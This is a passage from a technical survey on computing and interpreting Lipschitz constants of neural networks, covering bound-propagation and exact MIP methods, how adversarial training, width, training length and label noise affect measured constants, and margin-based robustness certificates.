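A global bound has to cover inputs that look nothing like images. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, instead bound the Jacobian at every point of an ℓ∞ ball around one input. They measure the output change by the logit that changes most, so the norm they need is the largest sum of absolute derivatives for any one logit. The method works like this:

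1. Find a lower and an upper limit on every hidden unit's input over the whole ball.
2. Use these limits to sort the units into those that are always on, those that are always off, and those that could be either.
3. Work backwards from the logits, as in an ordinary gradient calculation. A derivative passes unchanged through a unit that is always on, and becomes zero at a unit that is always off. At an undecided unit, multiply it by an unknown number between 0 and 1.
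4. Enclose each of these unknown products between two straight lines, so that the calculation can continue to the previous layer.
5. At the input, bound the sum of the absolute derivatives for each logit, and keep the largest.

The method relaxes the problem in its fourth step. Suppose the derivative d that reaches an undecided unit lies between −1.5 and 1.5. RecurJac, an earlier method, uses only the fact that the product also lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues place the product between 0.5d − 0.75 and 0.5d + 0.75. These two lines are half as far apart as RecurJac's limits, and they depend on d, so later steps can use what is known about d. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of straight lines is tighter.

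With more time, the method can also split an undecided unit into two cases, "on" and "off", and compute a bound for each. The larger bound is valid for the whole ball. Repeating this split on other undecided units is called branch and bound.

The table shows bounds averaged over the first 100 test images. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Shi and colleagues used branch and bound only on the two MNIST networks.

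| Network | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 20 units per hidden layer | 3,257 | 1,091 | 397 |
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,459 |
| CIFAR-10, 4-layer convolutional | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 |
| CIFAR-10, 6-layer convolutional | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 |
| TinyImageNet, 4-layer convolutional | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 |
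| TinyImageNet, 6-layer convolutional | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 |

The new bounds are much tighter, but the one for the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, 1,049,448, is still too large to be useful. It guarantees only that an attack of size 8/255 changes a logit by at most about 33,000.

A larger ball can also loosen the bound, because it leaves more units undecided. On a small network with synthetic data, the bound equalled the exact constant of 15.49 at a radius of 0.01. At 0.2, the bound without branch and bound was 40.34, which is looser than the product of the layer norms (33.02), even though the product covers all inputs. Branch and bound reduced the 40.34 to 32.70.

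Shi and colleagues trained each MNIST network from five random starting points but report no comparison of training methods. The standard deviation of the bounds was about 9% of the average for the fully connected network and 11% for the convolutional one, so a 10% difference between two training methods could easily be chance.

### Exact values

LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, computes the exact ℓ1 or ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network over a region with flat sides, such as an ℓ∞ ball. Each unit gets a variable a that must be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, so no unit is undecided in the final answer. If d is the derivative that reaches the unit during the backward pass, the derivative that leaves it is y = a · d.

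A product of two variables isn't linear, but four linear inequalities can replace it if d is known to lie between l and u:

y ≥ d − u(1 − a) and y ≤ d − l(1 − a)

y ≥ l · a and y ≤ u · a

The first line forces y to equal d when a = 1, and the second forces y to be zero when a = 0. The other steps of the gradient calculation are either already linear or need similar inequalities, so the whole problem becomes a mixed-integer program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers.

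A solver then searches the on-off patterns and discards groups that can't beat the best one found so far. Stopping the search early gives a valid upper bound. Letting each a take any value between 0 and 1 also gives one, and turns the problem into an ordinary linear program that Jordan and Dimakis call LipLP.

The table gives the average errors of other methods relative to the exact ℓ∞ constant. The MNIST networks had three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguished only ones from sevens. Their constants were computed over balls of radius 0.1. The synthetic networks had ten inputs, and their constants were computed over the whole unit cube.

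| Method | Type of value | Error, MNIST | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at 1,000 random points | Lower estimate | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | Estimate, no guarantee | −37% | +28% |
| LipLP | Upper bound | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip, a predecessor of RecurJac | Upper bound | +63% | +388% |
| Product of ℓ2 layer norms, converted to ℓ∞ | Upper bound | +213% | +997% |

CLEVER was too low on one kind of network and too high on the other. FastLip's bound was 1.6 times the true constant on MNIST and 4.9 times on the synthetic data, so its error factor varies with the network and region. The paper also lists LipSDP errors of +114% and +39%, but those figures come from the incorrect LipSDP-Network version.

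### Exact constants after adversarial training

Jordan and Dimakis also used LipMIP to compare training methods. They placed 256 random points in the unit square, gave 20 of them random labels from two classes, and gave each remaining point the label of the nearest of those 20. They trained networks with two inputs and hidden layers of 20, 40 and 20 units for 1,000 epochs, and calculated the exact Lipschitz constant over the square every 25 epochs.

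Adversarial training replaced every clean example with an FGSM example with a step size of 0.1. The other networks had standard training, either alone or with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty on the weights. Adversarial training kept the Lipschitz constant lower than any other method. The ℓ2 penalty (weight decay) gave a larger constant than standard training without a penalty.

These values are exact, so neither a failed search nor a loose bound can explain the difference. This makes them the clearest evidence that adversarial training can lower a true Lipschitz constant. The ℓ2 penalty result also agrees with Liang and Huang's finding that smaller weights don't reliably make a network smoother.

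The experiment's implications for images are less clear. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 in two dimensions is a square with an area of 0.04, so 256 of them have a total area about ten times that of the unit square. Adversarial training therefore constrained the network almost everywhere that LipMIP measured it. In an image dataset, the balls around the training images fill almost none of the input space. The experiment supports the claim that adversarial training lowers the constant where it places its examples, but doesn't show whether it does so elsewhere.

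The networks may also have differed in accuracy. With so many overlapping balls, points from opposite classes often lie within 0.1 of each other, and a network can't classify every attacked version of both correctly. Adversarial training at this radius may have produced a smoother network partly by letting it misclassify some of the points. Jordan and Dimakis chose the weight penalties so as not to affect training accuracy, but they don't mention a similar check for adversarial training.

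### Why a lower upper bound can mislead

Upper bounds can overestimate the Lipschitz constant by different factors for different networks. If network A has a true constant of 100 and its bound is 50 times too high, the bound is 5,000. If network B has a true constant of 120 and its bound is 10 times too high, the bound is 1,200. Judged by these bounds, B looks about four times smoother than A, although its true constant is higher.

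In practice, an upper bound can rank two networks in the wrong order. Shi and colleagues trained networks with 32 units per layer and different depths on synthetic data, and two were small enough for LipMIP to compute their exact local Lipschitz constants. The product of layer norms was 29.25 for the depth-2 network and 36.99 for the depth-4 network, which suggests that the deeper one is steeper. But the exact constants were 15.42 and 12.32, so the deeper one was less steep around the input tested.

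Even when upper bounds rank two networks correctly, the ratio between the bounds can be wrong. For the two CIFAR-10 networks in the table of bounds, the six-layer network's bound is 214 times the four-layer network's with the product, 158 times with RecurJac, and 56 times with the method of Shi and colleagues. On TinyImageNet the three ratios are 58, 30 and 5.5. The ratio falls each time the bound gets tighter, and the ratio of the exact values is unknown.

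Local bounds probably overestimate the Lipschitz constant less for adversarially trained networks. Bound propagation loses accuracy at undecided units, meaning those that could be on or off within the region. Roth and colleagues found that more units stayed on under noise around test images after adversarial training, which suggests that fewer would be undecided in a ball of the same size. The adversarially trained network would then have a tighter bound and look smoother even if both networks had the same constant. Global LipSDP bounds don't have this bias because they don't use a region, but their error can still differ between networks.

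A certified upper bound could still prove that adversarial training lowered the Lipschitz constant, if it were reasonably tight. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' lower estimate was 16 times as high for the standardly trained network as for the adversarially trained one, so an upper bound for the adversarially trained network would suffice if it were less than 16 times that network's lower estimate. But that network has 40 layers, far more than any image classifier Shi and colleagues tested.

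### How large a network the methods can handle

The methods differ greatly in the size of network they can handle:

| Method | What it gives | Large networks in the papers' experiments | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | Upper bound, global ℓ2 | 3,000 hidden units in one layer; 50,000 in 500 layers with splitting | About 12 minutes each |
| Bound propagation | Upper bound, local ℓ∞ | Six-layer convolutional networks, with about 94,000 hidden units on CIFAR-10 | 30 seconds on CIFAR-10, 137 on TinyImageNet |
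| LipMIP | Exact, local ℓ1 or ℓ∞ | 80 hidden units with two inputs; 60 with MNIST images | 69 seconds on average for MNIST |

LipMIP's limits depend on the region and the task as well as the number of units. When Shi and colleagues ran it on a ten-class MNIST network with 20 units per hidden layer, it didn't finish within two minutes, and its upper bound at that point was more than four times the product of the layer norms. Bound propagation handles far larger networks, but Shi and colleagues say that residual networks with tens of convolutional layers on ImageNet remain difficult. They also expect bound propagation to give much looser results for the ℓ2 norm.

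More recent work tries to make semidefinite programs practical for local bounds. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, add a test that can confirm when a bound is exact. Their programs are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input. Such a reduction is plausible because units that stay off near that input contribute nothing, and units that stay on act linearly.

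*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* speeds up the calculation by splitting LipSDP's large semidefinite program into a sequence of small ones and passing a matrix from each stage to the next, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the depth. A faster variant replaces each small program with a formula. The method also uses the input region to narrow the range of slopes for each unit. A ReLU that is on throughout the region has a slope of 1, while one that might switch on or off within the region can have any slope from 0 to 1. As the region shrinks, fewer units might switch, and the bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the centre.

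### Certified bounds after other kinds of training

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* also compares two MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 128 units, one trained in the standard way and one trained for robustness. At every radius from 1/2 to 1/256, the robust network had smaller certified local bounds and attacks fooled it less often. Its training used Jacobian regularisation, not adversarial examples, so the comparison provides only indirect evidence about adversarial training.

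The results at the smallest radii are probably the most reliable, because the bounds there are closest to the true constants. They are also the least surprising, since training penalised almost exactly the norm of the Jacobian near the data.

Pauli and colleagues penalised the LipSDP bound during training, using only the valid form of the constraint. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 50 units, the bound fell from 96.6 under standard training to 8.74, while clean accuracy hardly changed (96.65% and 96.45%). An ℓ2 penalty on the weights gave a similar bound of 9.49, but accuracy dropped to 90.58%.

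So a network can be trained to have a certified bound 11 times lower without using adversarial examples and with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of the reduction may come from smaller logits, since the cross-entropy loss rose from 0.09 to 0.20 while the accuracy stayed about the same. Pauli and colleagues tested the networks on images with random noise, but not against adversarial attacks. The penalised network did better at low noise levels.

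## Network size, training length and data

A network's measured Lipschitz constant can change by a large factor even when the training method stays the same, because it also depends on how long the network trained, how wide and deep it is, and how noisy its labels are. A comparison of training methods has to keep these factors equal, because otherwise they may cause a difference that gets attributed to adversarial training.

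### Training length and depth

In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) tracked a lower estimate and an upper bound of the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant in networks without adversarial training. The lower estimate is the largest Jacobian norm over the training inputs, and the upper bound is the product of the layer norms.

One of their networks had a single hidden layer of 256 units and was trained on MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 short signals of 40 numbers each. The lower estimate of its Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold over training, and the upper bound grew 66-fold. In a single run, the lower estimate was 0.37 before training, 1.3 after 1,000 epochs, 8.0 after 5,000, 9.9 after 10,000 and 19.4 after 50,000. Late in training it grew roughly as the number of epochs to the power 0.46, so training twice as long raised it by about 38%. The constant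 behaved similarly with a squared-error loss, which suggests that the growth was not simply due to cross-entropy's tendency to push logits ever higher.

Two networks trained for the same number of epochs may not be equally close to convergence. The same kind of network reached a nearly flat training loss after 1,100 epochs with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, but needed 83,000 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Adversarial training has a harder objective than standard training, so an adversarially trained network may also be further from convergence than a standardly trained one after the same number of epochs.

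The upper bound and the lower estimate can also change at very different rates. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, the upper bound was already about 10²⁷ before training, and the gap between the two values reached about 40 orders of magnitude. Their fitted trends imply that over the last 30 of 90 epochs the lower estimate rose by about 22%, while the upper bound rose about 20-fold. (Vision transformers have no such upper bound at all, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs.)

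Khromov and Singh argue that, in the region where the data lie, the lower estimate is much closer to the true constant than the upper bound is. They tested this on a problem with two inputs and 45 training points, where a grid of a million points gave a constant of 144.2. The lower estimate was 135.8 and the upper bound was 389.1. On ImageNet, they took the 1,000 images with the highest Jacobian norms for a ResNet-18 and averaged them in pairs. The norms at these averaged images were higher than at ordinary training images, but less than twice as high.

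This evidence may not apply to adversarially trained networks. In the two-input problem, the output changed fastest near the decision boundary, which ran close to the training points. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from these points, so the Jacobian at the training inputs could underestimate the steepest slope by more. The lower estimate would then exaggerate the difference between the two training methods.

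In trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units, doubling the depth raised the lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant about 4-fold and the upper bound about 10-fold. Before training, doubling the depth reduced the lower estimate almost 6-fold, so the increase comes from training and not from the extra layers themselves.

### Width

Width has opposite effects in different experiments. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width to sort small photographs from CIFAR-100 into 20 classes, using 50,000 training images. Both the lower estimate and the upper bound of the Lipschitz constant rose with width until the network had about as many parameters as training images, then fell. The test loss followed the same pattern, known as double descent. The usual explanation is that a network with barely enough parameters to fit its training data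 can only fit it with a function that changes sharply, while a larger network can fit it with a smoother function.

Wu, Chen and colleagues found in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) that increasing the width of adversarially trained networks made their predictions less stable. They split robust accuracy into two conditions: the network must classify the clean image correctly, and no perturbation within the attack radius may change its prediction. Their measure of stability, called perturbation stability, is the share of images that meet the second condition, whether or not the prediction is correct.

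The table gives their results for 34-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The width factor multiplies the number of channels. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Training method | Width factor | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 77.3% | 66.5% | 48.0% |
| Adversarial training | 5 | 85.8% | 62.2% | 50.9% |
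| Adversarial training | 10 | 85.6% | 61.6% | 50.1% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| TRADES, weight 18 | 10 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

Increasing the network's width from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy because the gain in clean accuracy outweighed the loss of stability. From 5 to 10, clean accuracy hardly changed and robust accuracy fell by less than a point. A stronger penalty restored the widest network's stability and gave it the best robust accuracy in the table. The best TRADES weight among those tested was 9 for the narrowest network, 12 for the middle one and 18 for the widest. Comparing two widths at the same penalty weight can therefore favor one of them.

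Local constants showed the same trend. Wu and colleagues took the largest ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient over ten attack steps and found that wider TRADES networks generally had larger values throughout training. This measures the constant of the loss, so it also depends on how confident the network is. Wu and colleagues support the result with a theorem that the gradient norm is at most of the order of √(width × depth) in very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. This support is weak because the upper bound can grow with width even if the gradient doesn't.

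The two results may still be compatible. In Khromov and Singh's experiments, the constant also rose with width while the networks were too small to fit their training data. Adversarial training requires a network to fit every attacked version of each image, which takes more capacity, so even large adversarially trained networks may still be in the range where the constant rises with width. Neither paper tests this. If this is right, widening a network could lower its constant under standard training and raise it under adversarial training, and a ratio measured at one width wouldn't hold at another.

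### Label noise

Training on wrong labels raises a network's Lipschitz constant, as long as the network has the capacity to fit them. Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and trained networks of many widths on each version. The lower estimate of the constant first rose with the share of shuffled labels and then fell. The fall began at a higher share in wider networks, and the widest networks fitted random labels more smoothly than smaller ones did.

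The Lipschitz constant falls because a network too small to memorise random labels minimises its loss by giving every input the same output, which makes the constant zero. Adversarial training may also leave some wrong labels unfitted, because fitting a mislabelled image among correctly labelled neighbours requires a steep change in output, which the adversarial loss penalises.

### The law of robustness

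Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels sets a minimum on the global ℓ2 constant. The minimum depends on the number of training examples n, the dimension of the inputs d and the number of parameters p. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.
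- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average on almost all inputs. Gaussian data in high dimensions and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property.
- The labels contain noise, so that even a perfect predictor has an average squared error of σ² > 0.
- The function's squared error on the training set is below σ² by some amount g, so it has fitted part of the noise.

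With high probability, every such function then satisfies

L(f) ≥ roughly (g/σ) · √(nd/p)

where "roughly" leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips between +1 and −1. A function with Lipschitz constant L stays near its average, so it can't be close to +1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others. By isoperimetry, the chance that one fixed function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters contains about exp(p) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

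MNIST has n = 60,000 training images. Each has 784 pixels, but the images vary in far fewer independent ways, and Bubeck and Sellke consider effective dimensions between 15 and 150. With d = 15, nd is 900,000, so the minimum Lipschitz constant is √9 = 3 for a network with 100,000 parameters and 1 for a network with 900,000. Because the bound omits constant factors, only the ratio of these minimums is meaningful. Nine times as many parameters allow a Lipschitz constant a third as large. With d = 784, the minimum for the smaller network would be about 22 instead of 3.

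Bubeck and Sellke compare their universal law of robustness with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law would require between 1 and 10 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke describe the comparison as highly speculative, partly because the experiments used ℓ∞ attacks and measured robust accuracy on test images instead of a Lipschitz constant.

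The law sets the same minimum Lipschitz constant for any two networks of the same size that fit the same data equally well, so it doesn't by itself predict any difference between standard and adversarial training. If the minimum is 3, one network could have a constant of 5 and the other 500, and either could be the adversarially trained one. The training method affects the minimum only through the fit, and if adversarial training leaves the training error above σ², the law sets no minimum. Bubeck and Sellke make a similar point about stopping training early, which could avoid the need for a large network. The law also applies to the global constant, whereas searches near data points measure a local one.

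### Later versions of the law

The isoperimetry condition may not hold for real images. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved weaker lower bounds for any data in a bounded region: √(n/p) for networks with p parameters, and n^(1/d) for functions of any kind. If n points fill a d-dimensional cube, neighbours are about n^(−1/d) apart, and noise will give some neighbours different labels, so a function that fits those labels needs a slope of about n^(1/d). With d = 10, ten times as much data raises the n^(1/d) bound by only 26%, whereas √(nd/p) would more than triple.

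Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect these laws to the robust generalisation gap, which is the error under attack on new data minus the error under attack on training data. Suppose a function with constant L has a training error of σ² − g, and an attacker can move each input by ρ. The attack changes each output by at most Lρ, so it raises the average squared error on the training data by at most 2Lρσ + L²ρ². On new data, no function can have an error below σ². The gap is therefore at least

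g − (2Lρσ + L²ρ²)

With σ = 0.5, g = 0.1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.05, that is 0.1 − 0.0525, or about 0.05. A smooth function that fits noise must do worse under attack on new data than on its training data. Mandal and colleagues combine this with limits on how complex a set of Lipschitz functions can be, and recover the n^(1/d) minimum. In a revised version of the paper, the minimum grows this way when the attack radius is zero, but at any fixed positive radius it stops growing once n is large.

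The first version also reports measurements, which the revision drops. Mandal and colleagues used standard training on MNIST for networks at 100 combinations of width and data size, with about 25,000 to 2.4 million parameters and 1,000 to 10,000 images. They squashed each logit into the range from −1 to 1 and took the largest ratio of output change to input distance over all pairs of training images.

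| | Power of n | Power of p |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Bubeck and Sellke | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wu, Huang and Zhang, with d = 10 | 0.1 | 0 |

They conclude that MNIST behaves more as Wu, Huang and Zhang predict, but the measurements are poor evidence for this. The fit explains only 31% of the variation, and both laws give minimums, which a network's constant can exceed by any amount. The choice of ratio is a bigger problem. Squashed outputs differ by at most 2, so the ratio can't exceed 2 divided by the distance between the two images. Once a network separates the classes confidently, the result depends mostly on the distance between the nearest images of different classes. That distance shrinks as images are added but doesn't depend on the number of parameters, which would produce about the pattern in the table however steep the network is between the images. The experiment also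 includes no adversarially trained networks.

### Training inputs and test inputs

Robust accuracy is much lower on test images than on training images, so adversarial training probably flattens a network more around its training images than around new ones. If so, a constant measured at training images would overstate the flattening around new ones. Yang et al. and Roth et al. used test images. Khromov and Singh used training data, as did Mandal et al. Wu, Chen et al. apparently did too, since they took their gradients from the attacks made during training.

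The difference is even larger for the gradient of the loss, which shrinks as the margin grows. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 4 at a training image and −1 at a misclassified test image, and the margin changes equally fast around both. The loss gradient is then about 41 times larger at the test image.

Results can also depend on when in training a network is measured. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images can peak and then decline, which researchers call robust overfitting. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that the decline came mainly from falling stability, not from clean accuracy. They measured stability for each network width when robust accuracy peaked. A study that measures the final network instead could find it less smooth on test images, even with the same training method.

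### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The ideal comparison would train one architecture both ways on the same data, follow the constant through training, and report it on training and test inputs alongside the accuracy on each. The main comparisons of standard and adversarial training used some of these controls:

| Control | What the comparisons did |
|---|---|
| Width and depth | Yang and colleagues, Roth and colleagues, Liang and Huang, and Jordan and Dimakis each trained the same architecture both ways |
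| Training length and learning rate | Jordan and Dimakis measured the constant every 25 epochs; Liang and Huang don't specify the learning rate of their standard networks |
| Accuracy | Fazlyab and colleagues required at least 95% clean accuracy; Yang and colleagues report accuracy but don't match it, and on CIFAR-10 the two networks differ by 10 points |
| Inputs | Yang and colleagues and Roth and colleagues used test images; Jordan and Dimakis covered the whole input square; layer norms and LipSDP bounds don't depend on inputs |
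| Repeated runs | Yang and colleagues report single runs |
| Output scale | Yang and colleagues don't report margins |

The missing controls are unlikely to explain the largest differences Yang and colleagues found. The networks had the same width and depth under both methods. Underfitting can't explain the differences on CIFAR-10 either, because the adversarially trained network fitted its clean training images almost perfectly.

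If the constant grows as the number of epochs to the power 0.46 to 0.49, as in the late-training trends of Khromov and Singh, a difference in training length could explain a 16-fold gap only if the standard network trained roughly 300 to 400 times as long. The 4-fold gap on the larger MNIST network would require training about 20 times as long, or less if one network was still early in training, when the constant grows faster.

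## What a smaller constant says about robustness

A smaller Lipschitz constant guarantees more robustness only if the network's margins don't shrink along with it. Adversarially trained networks tend to have smaller margins too, so the ratio between two measured constants exaggerates the difference in robustness. A network with a large constant can also be robust if the regions where its output changes quickly are away from the data.

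### The margin certificate

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved how large a perturbation a network is sure to withstand. Let m be the margin at an image, and let L be an upper bound on the ℓ2 constant of the logits in a ball around it. A perturbation that stays inside the ball can't change the prediction if its ℓ2 size is below

m / (√2 · L)

A perturbation of size s moves the logits by an ℓ2 distance of at most Ls. For a given distance, the gap between the predicted class and a rival shrinks most when the predicted class's logit falls and the rival's rises by the same amount. If each changes by a, the logits move a distance of √2 · a and the gap shrinks by 2a, which is √2 times as much. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 · Ls, which is less than m for any s below the limit.

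The margin matters as much as the constant. A network with margin m = 10 and constant L = 100 has a guaranteed radius of 10/141, or 0.071. A second network with m = 2 and L = 10 has a guaranteed radius of 2/14.1, or 0.141. The second network's constant is ten times smaller, but its radius is only twice as large because its margin is five times smaller.

The robustness guarantee requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but a search near data points gives only a lower bound. If the true constant is 100 and the search finds 50, a margin of 10 seems to guarantee a radius of 0.141, but the true constant guarantees only 0.071.

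Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that is often tighter. It bounds the constant of the network up to the last hidden layer and multiplies that bound by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in the final layer. Suppose those vectors are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The final layer's ℓ2 norm is √18, so the simple formula divides the margin by √2 × √18 = 6 times the bound for the earlier layers. The vectors are 2 apart, so the tighter version divides the margin by 2 times that bound, which makes the guaranteed radius three times as large.

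### The scale of the logits

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number a also multiplies the margin m and the Lipschitz constant L by a. The ratio m/L stays the same, and so do all the predictions, including those on attacked images.

Yang and colleagues measured a constant of 426 for a standardly trained CIFAR-10 network and 26 for an adversarially trained one. Dividing the first network's logits by 16 would lower its constant to about 27, but attacks would still fool it on almost every image.

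Rescaling doesn't change which perturbations fool a network, but it can change whether an attack finds them. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy is the gradient of the margin divided by 1 + eᵐ. At a margin of 110, the divisor is about 6 × 10⁴⁷. Single-precision arithmetic rounds numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, so an attack that follows this gradient may never leave its starting point. An attacker can avoid this by dividing the logits by a suitable number, called a temperature. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that choosing a temperature on validation data significantly reduced the apparent robustness of over-confident models, but worked less well for models with unusually low confidence.

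Some estimates of robustness depend on the scale even though robustness itself doesn't. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, estimate the distance to a misclassification as

(ℓ₀ − loss(x)) / ‖∇ₓ loss(x)‖

where ℓ₀ is the smallest loss at which the network gets the image wrong. For two classes, ℓ₀ is log 2, or 0.69. Take the earlier linear example, with a margin of 2 and an ℓ∞ constant of 11. The true distance is 2/11 = 0.18 and the estimate is 0.43. Multiplying the logits by 5 leaves the true distance at 0.18 but raises the estimate to about 278. Dividing the margin by the constant of the margin gives 0.18 both times.

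### Margins after adversarial training

Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, trained a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attack radii of 4, 8 and 16. They define the margin as the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so it is negative when the network is wrong. As the radius grew, the margins on test images clustered more tightly around zero, robust accuracy rose, and clean accuracy fell.

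Wen and colleagues infer that adversarial training makes the network smoother, because its outputs now vary less across the test images. The margins alone don't establish this, since dividing all the logits by 5 would also bring the margins closer to zero. The increase in robust accuracy is better evidence of a real change, because rescaling can affect robust accuracy only by weakening or strengthening the attack. They also found that the singular values of most layers became less spread out. This is compatible with the large layer norms of adversarially trained networks, since the spread can shrink while the largest singular value stays the same or grows.

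*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022), a larger study of confidence, reports a similar overall trend. Adversarially trained models were less over-confident than standardly trained ones, and their confidence was useful for rejecting wrong predictions.

The cross-entropy loss gives one reason to expect this. Suppose a two-class network classifies 80% of its attacked training images correctly with a margin of s, and the other 20% incorrectly with a margin of −s. Its average loss is

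0.8 · log(1 + e⁻ˢ) + 0.2 · log(1 + eˢ)

which is lowest at s = log 4, or about 1.4. Larger logits would reduce the loss on the correct images slightly and increase it a lot on the wrong ones. A standardly trained network that fits all its clean training images has no such wrong answers to hold its logits down. The argument is weaker for an adversarially trained network that fits nearly all its attacked training images.

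None of these papers gives the constant divided by the margin. But we can make a rough estimate from published robust accuracies, because the radius a network withstands doesn't depend on the scale of its logits. The standardly trained ResNet-18 of Liang and Huang had 37% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues had 43.5% at about 8/255. So adversarial training made the radius at which robust accuracy is around 40% roughly eight times larger.

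If that radius is proportional to the margin divided by the constant, a 16-fold smaller constant and an eightfold larger radius imply that the margins halved. Dividing the constants by the margins would then reduce the 16-fold gap to about eightfold. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It combines different networks and attacks, and Liang and Huang's VGG-11 network kept 60% at 1/255, which would make the gap smaller. The search also covered a ball eight times wider than the distance at which the standard network typically fails, and the constant may be different closer to the image.

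A better study would divide the margin by the constant at each image and report the distribution of the ratios, because averages can misrepresent individual images. If one image has a margin of 1 and a constant of 100, and another has a margin of 10 and a constant of 10, the ratios are 0.01 and 1. The average margin divided by the average constant is 0.1, which is ten times the first ratio and a tenth of the second.

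### Robust networks with large constants

A small global constant isn't necessary for robustness. Suppose a classifier has one input and one output, the sign of its output gives the class, and the two classes lie at x = 1 and x = −1. The function clip(20x, −1, 1) multiplies x by 20 and limits the result to the range from −1 to 1. It climbs steeply between x = −0.05 and x = 0.05 and is flat elsewhere. The function 0.5(x − 0.8) is a line with a gentle slope that crosses zero at x = 0.8. Both functions classify the two points correctly.

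| | clip(20x, −1, 1) | 0.5(x − 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz constant | 20 | 0.5 |
| Output at x = 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Radius that the global constant guarantees at x = 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| True distance from x = 1 to the decision boundary | 1 | 0.2 |

The clipped function has a constant 40 times larger and is five times more robust at x = 1. (With a single output, the guaranteed radius is the size of the output divided by the constant, without the √2.)

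A local constant with one end fixed at the data point gives the correct radius here. Within distance 1 of x = 1, the ratio of output change to input change is largest at x = 0, where the output has fallen by 1 over a distance of 1. The constant is therefore 1, and the guaranteed radius is 1/1 = 1, which is the true distance. If both ends can move, the constant over the same ball is 20, because the ball includes part of the steep stretch.

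Even a large local constant doesn't prove that a network is vulnerable. Suppose a network's two logits are g(x) + 1 and g(x), where g changes very fast around every image. Both logits have large local constants, but the margin between them is always 1, so no attack can change the prediction. The g terms cancel if one measures the constant of the difference between the logits, as CLEVER does.

Liang and Huang prove that a neural network can be perfectly robust and have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant. They assume that inputs from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, so balls of radius ε around inputs from different classes never touch. A continuous function can then equal the class number throughout each class's balls. By the universal approximation theorem, some network stays within 0.1 of this function on all the balls. Rounding its output to the nearest class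 number gives the correct class for every attack of size ε.

To make the constant large, they also prescribe the output in two boxes far from the data, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The target is −1.1 in the box where all coordinates lie between 2 and 3, and 0.1 in the box where they all lie between u and 4, with u slightly above 3. The output of a network within 0.1 of both targets must rise by at least 1 from (3, 3, …, 3) to (u, u, …, u). If u = 3.001, these points are 0.001 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so the constant is at least 1,000. Moving u closer to 3 raises this lower bound.

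The proof doesn't limit the size of the network or show that training would find such a network. The steep part also lies outside the range of valid pixel values, so neither an attack nor a search near test images would reach it. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust the global constant as a measure of robustness, but it doesn't make the measured local constants less relevant.

### Accurate classifiers with small constants

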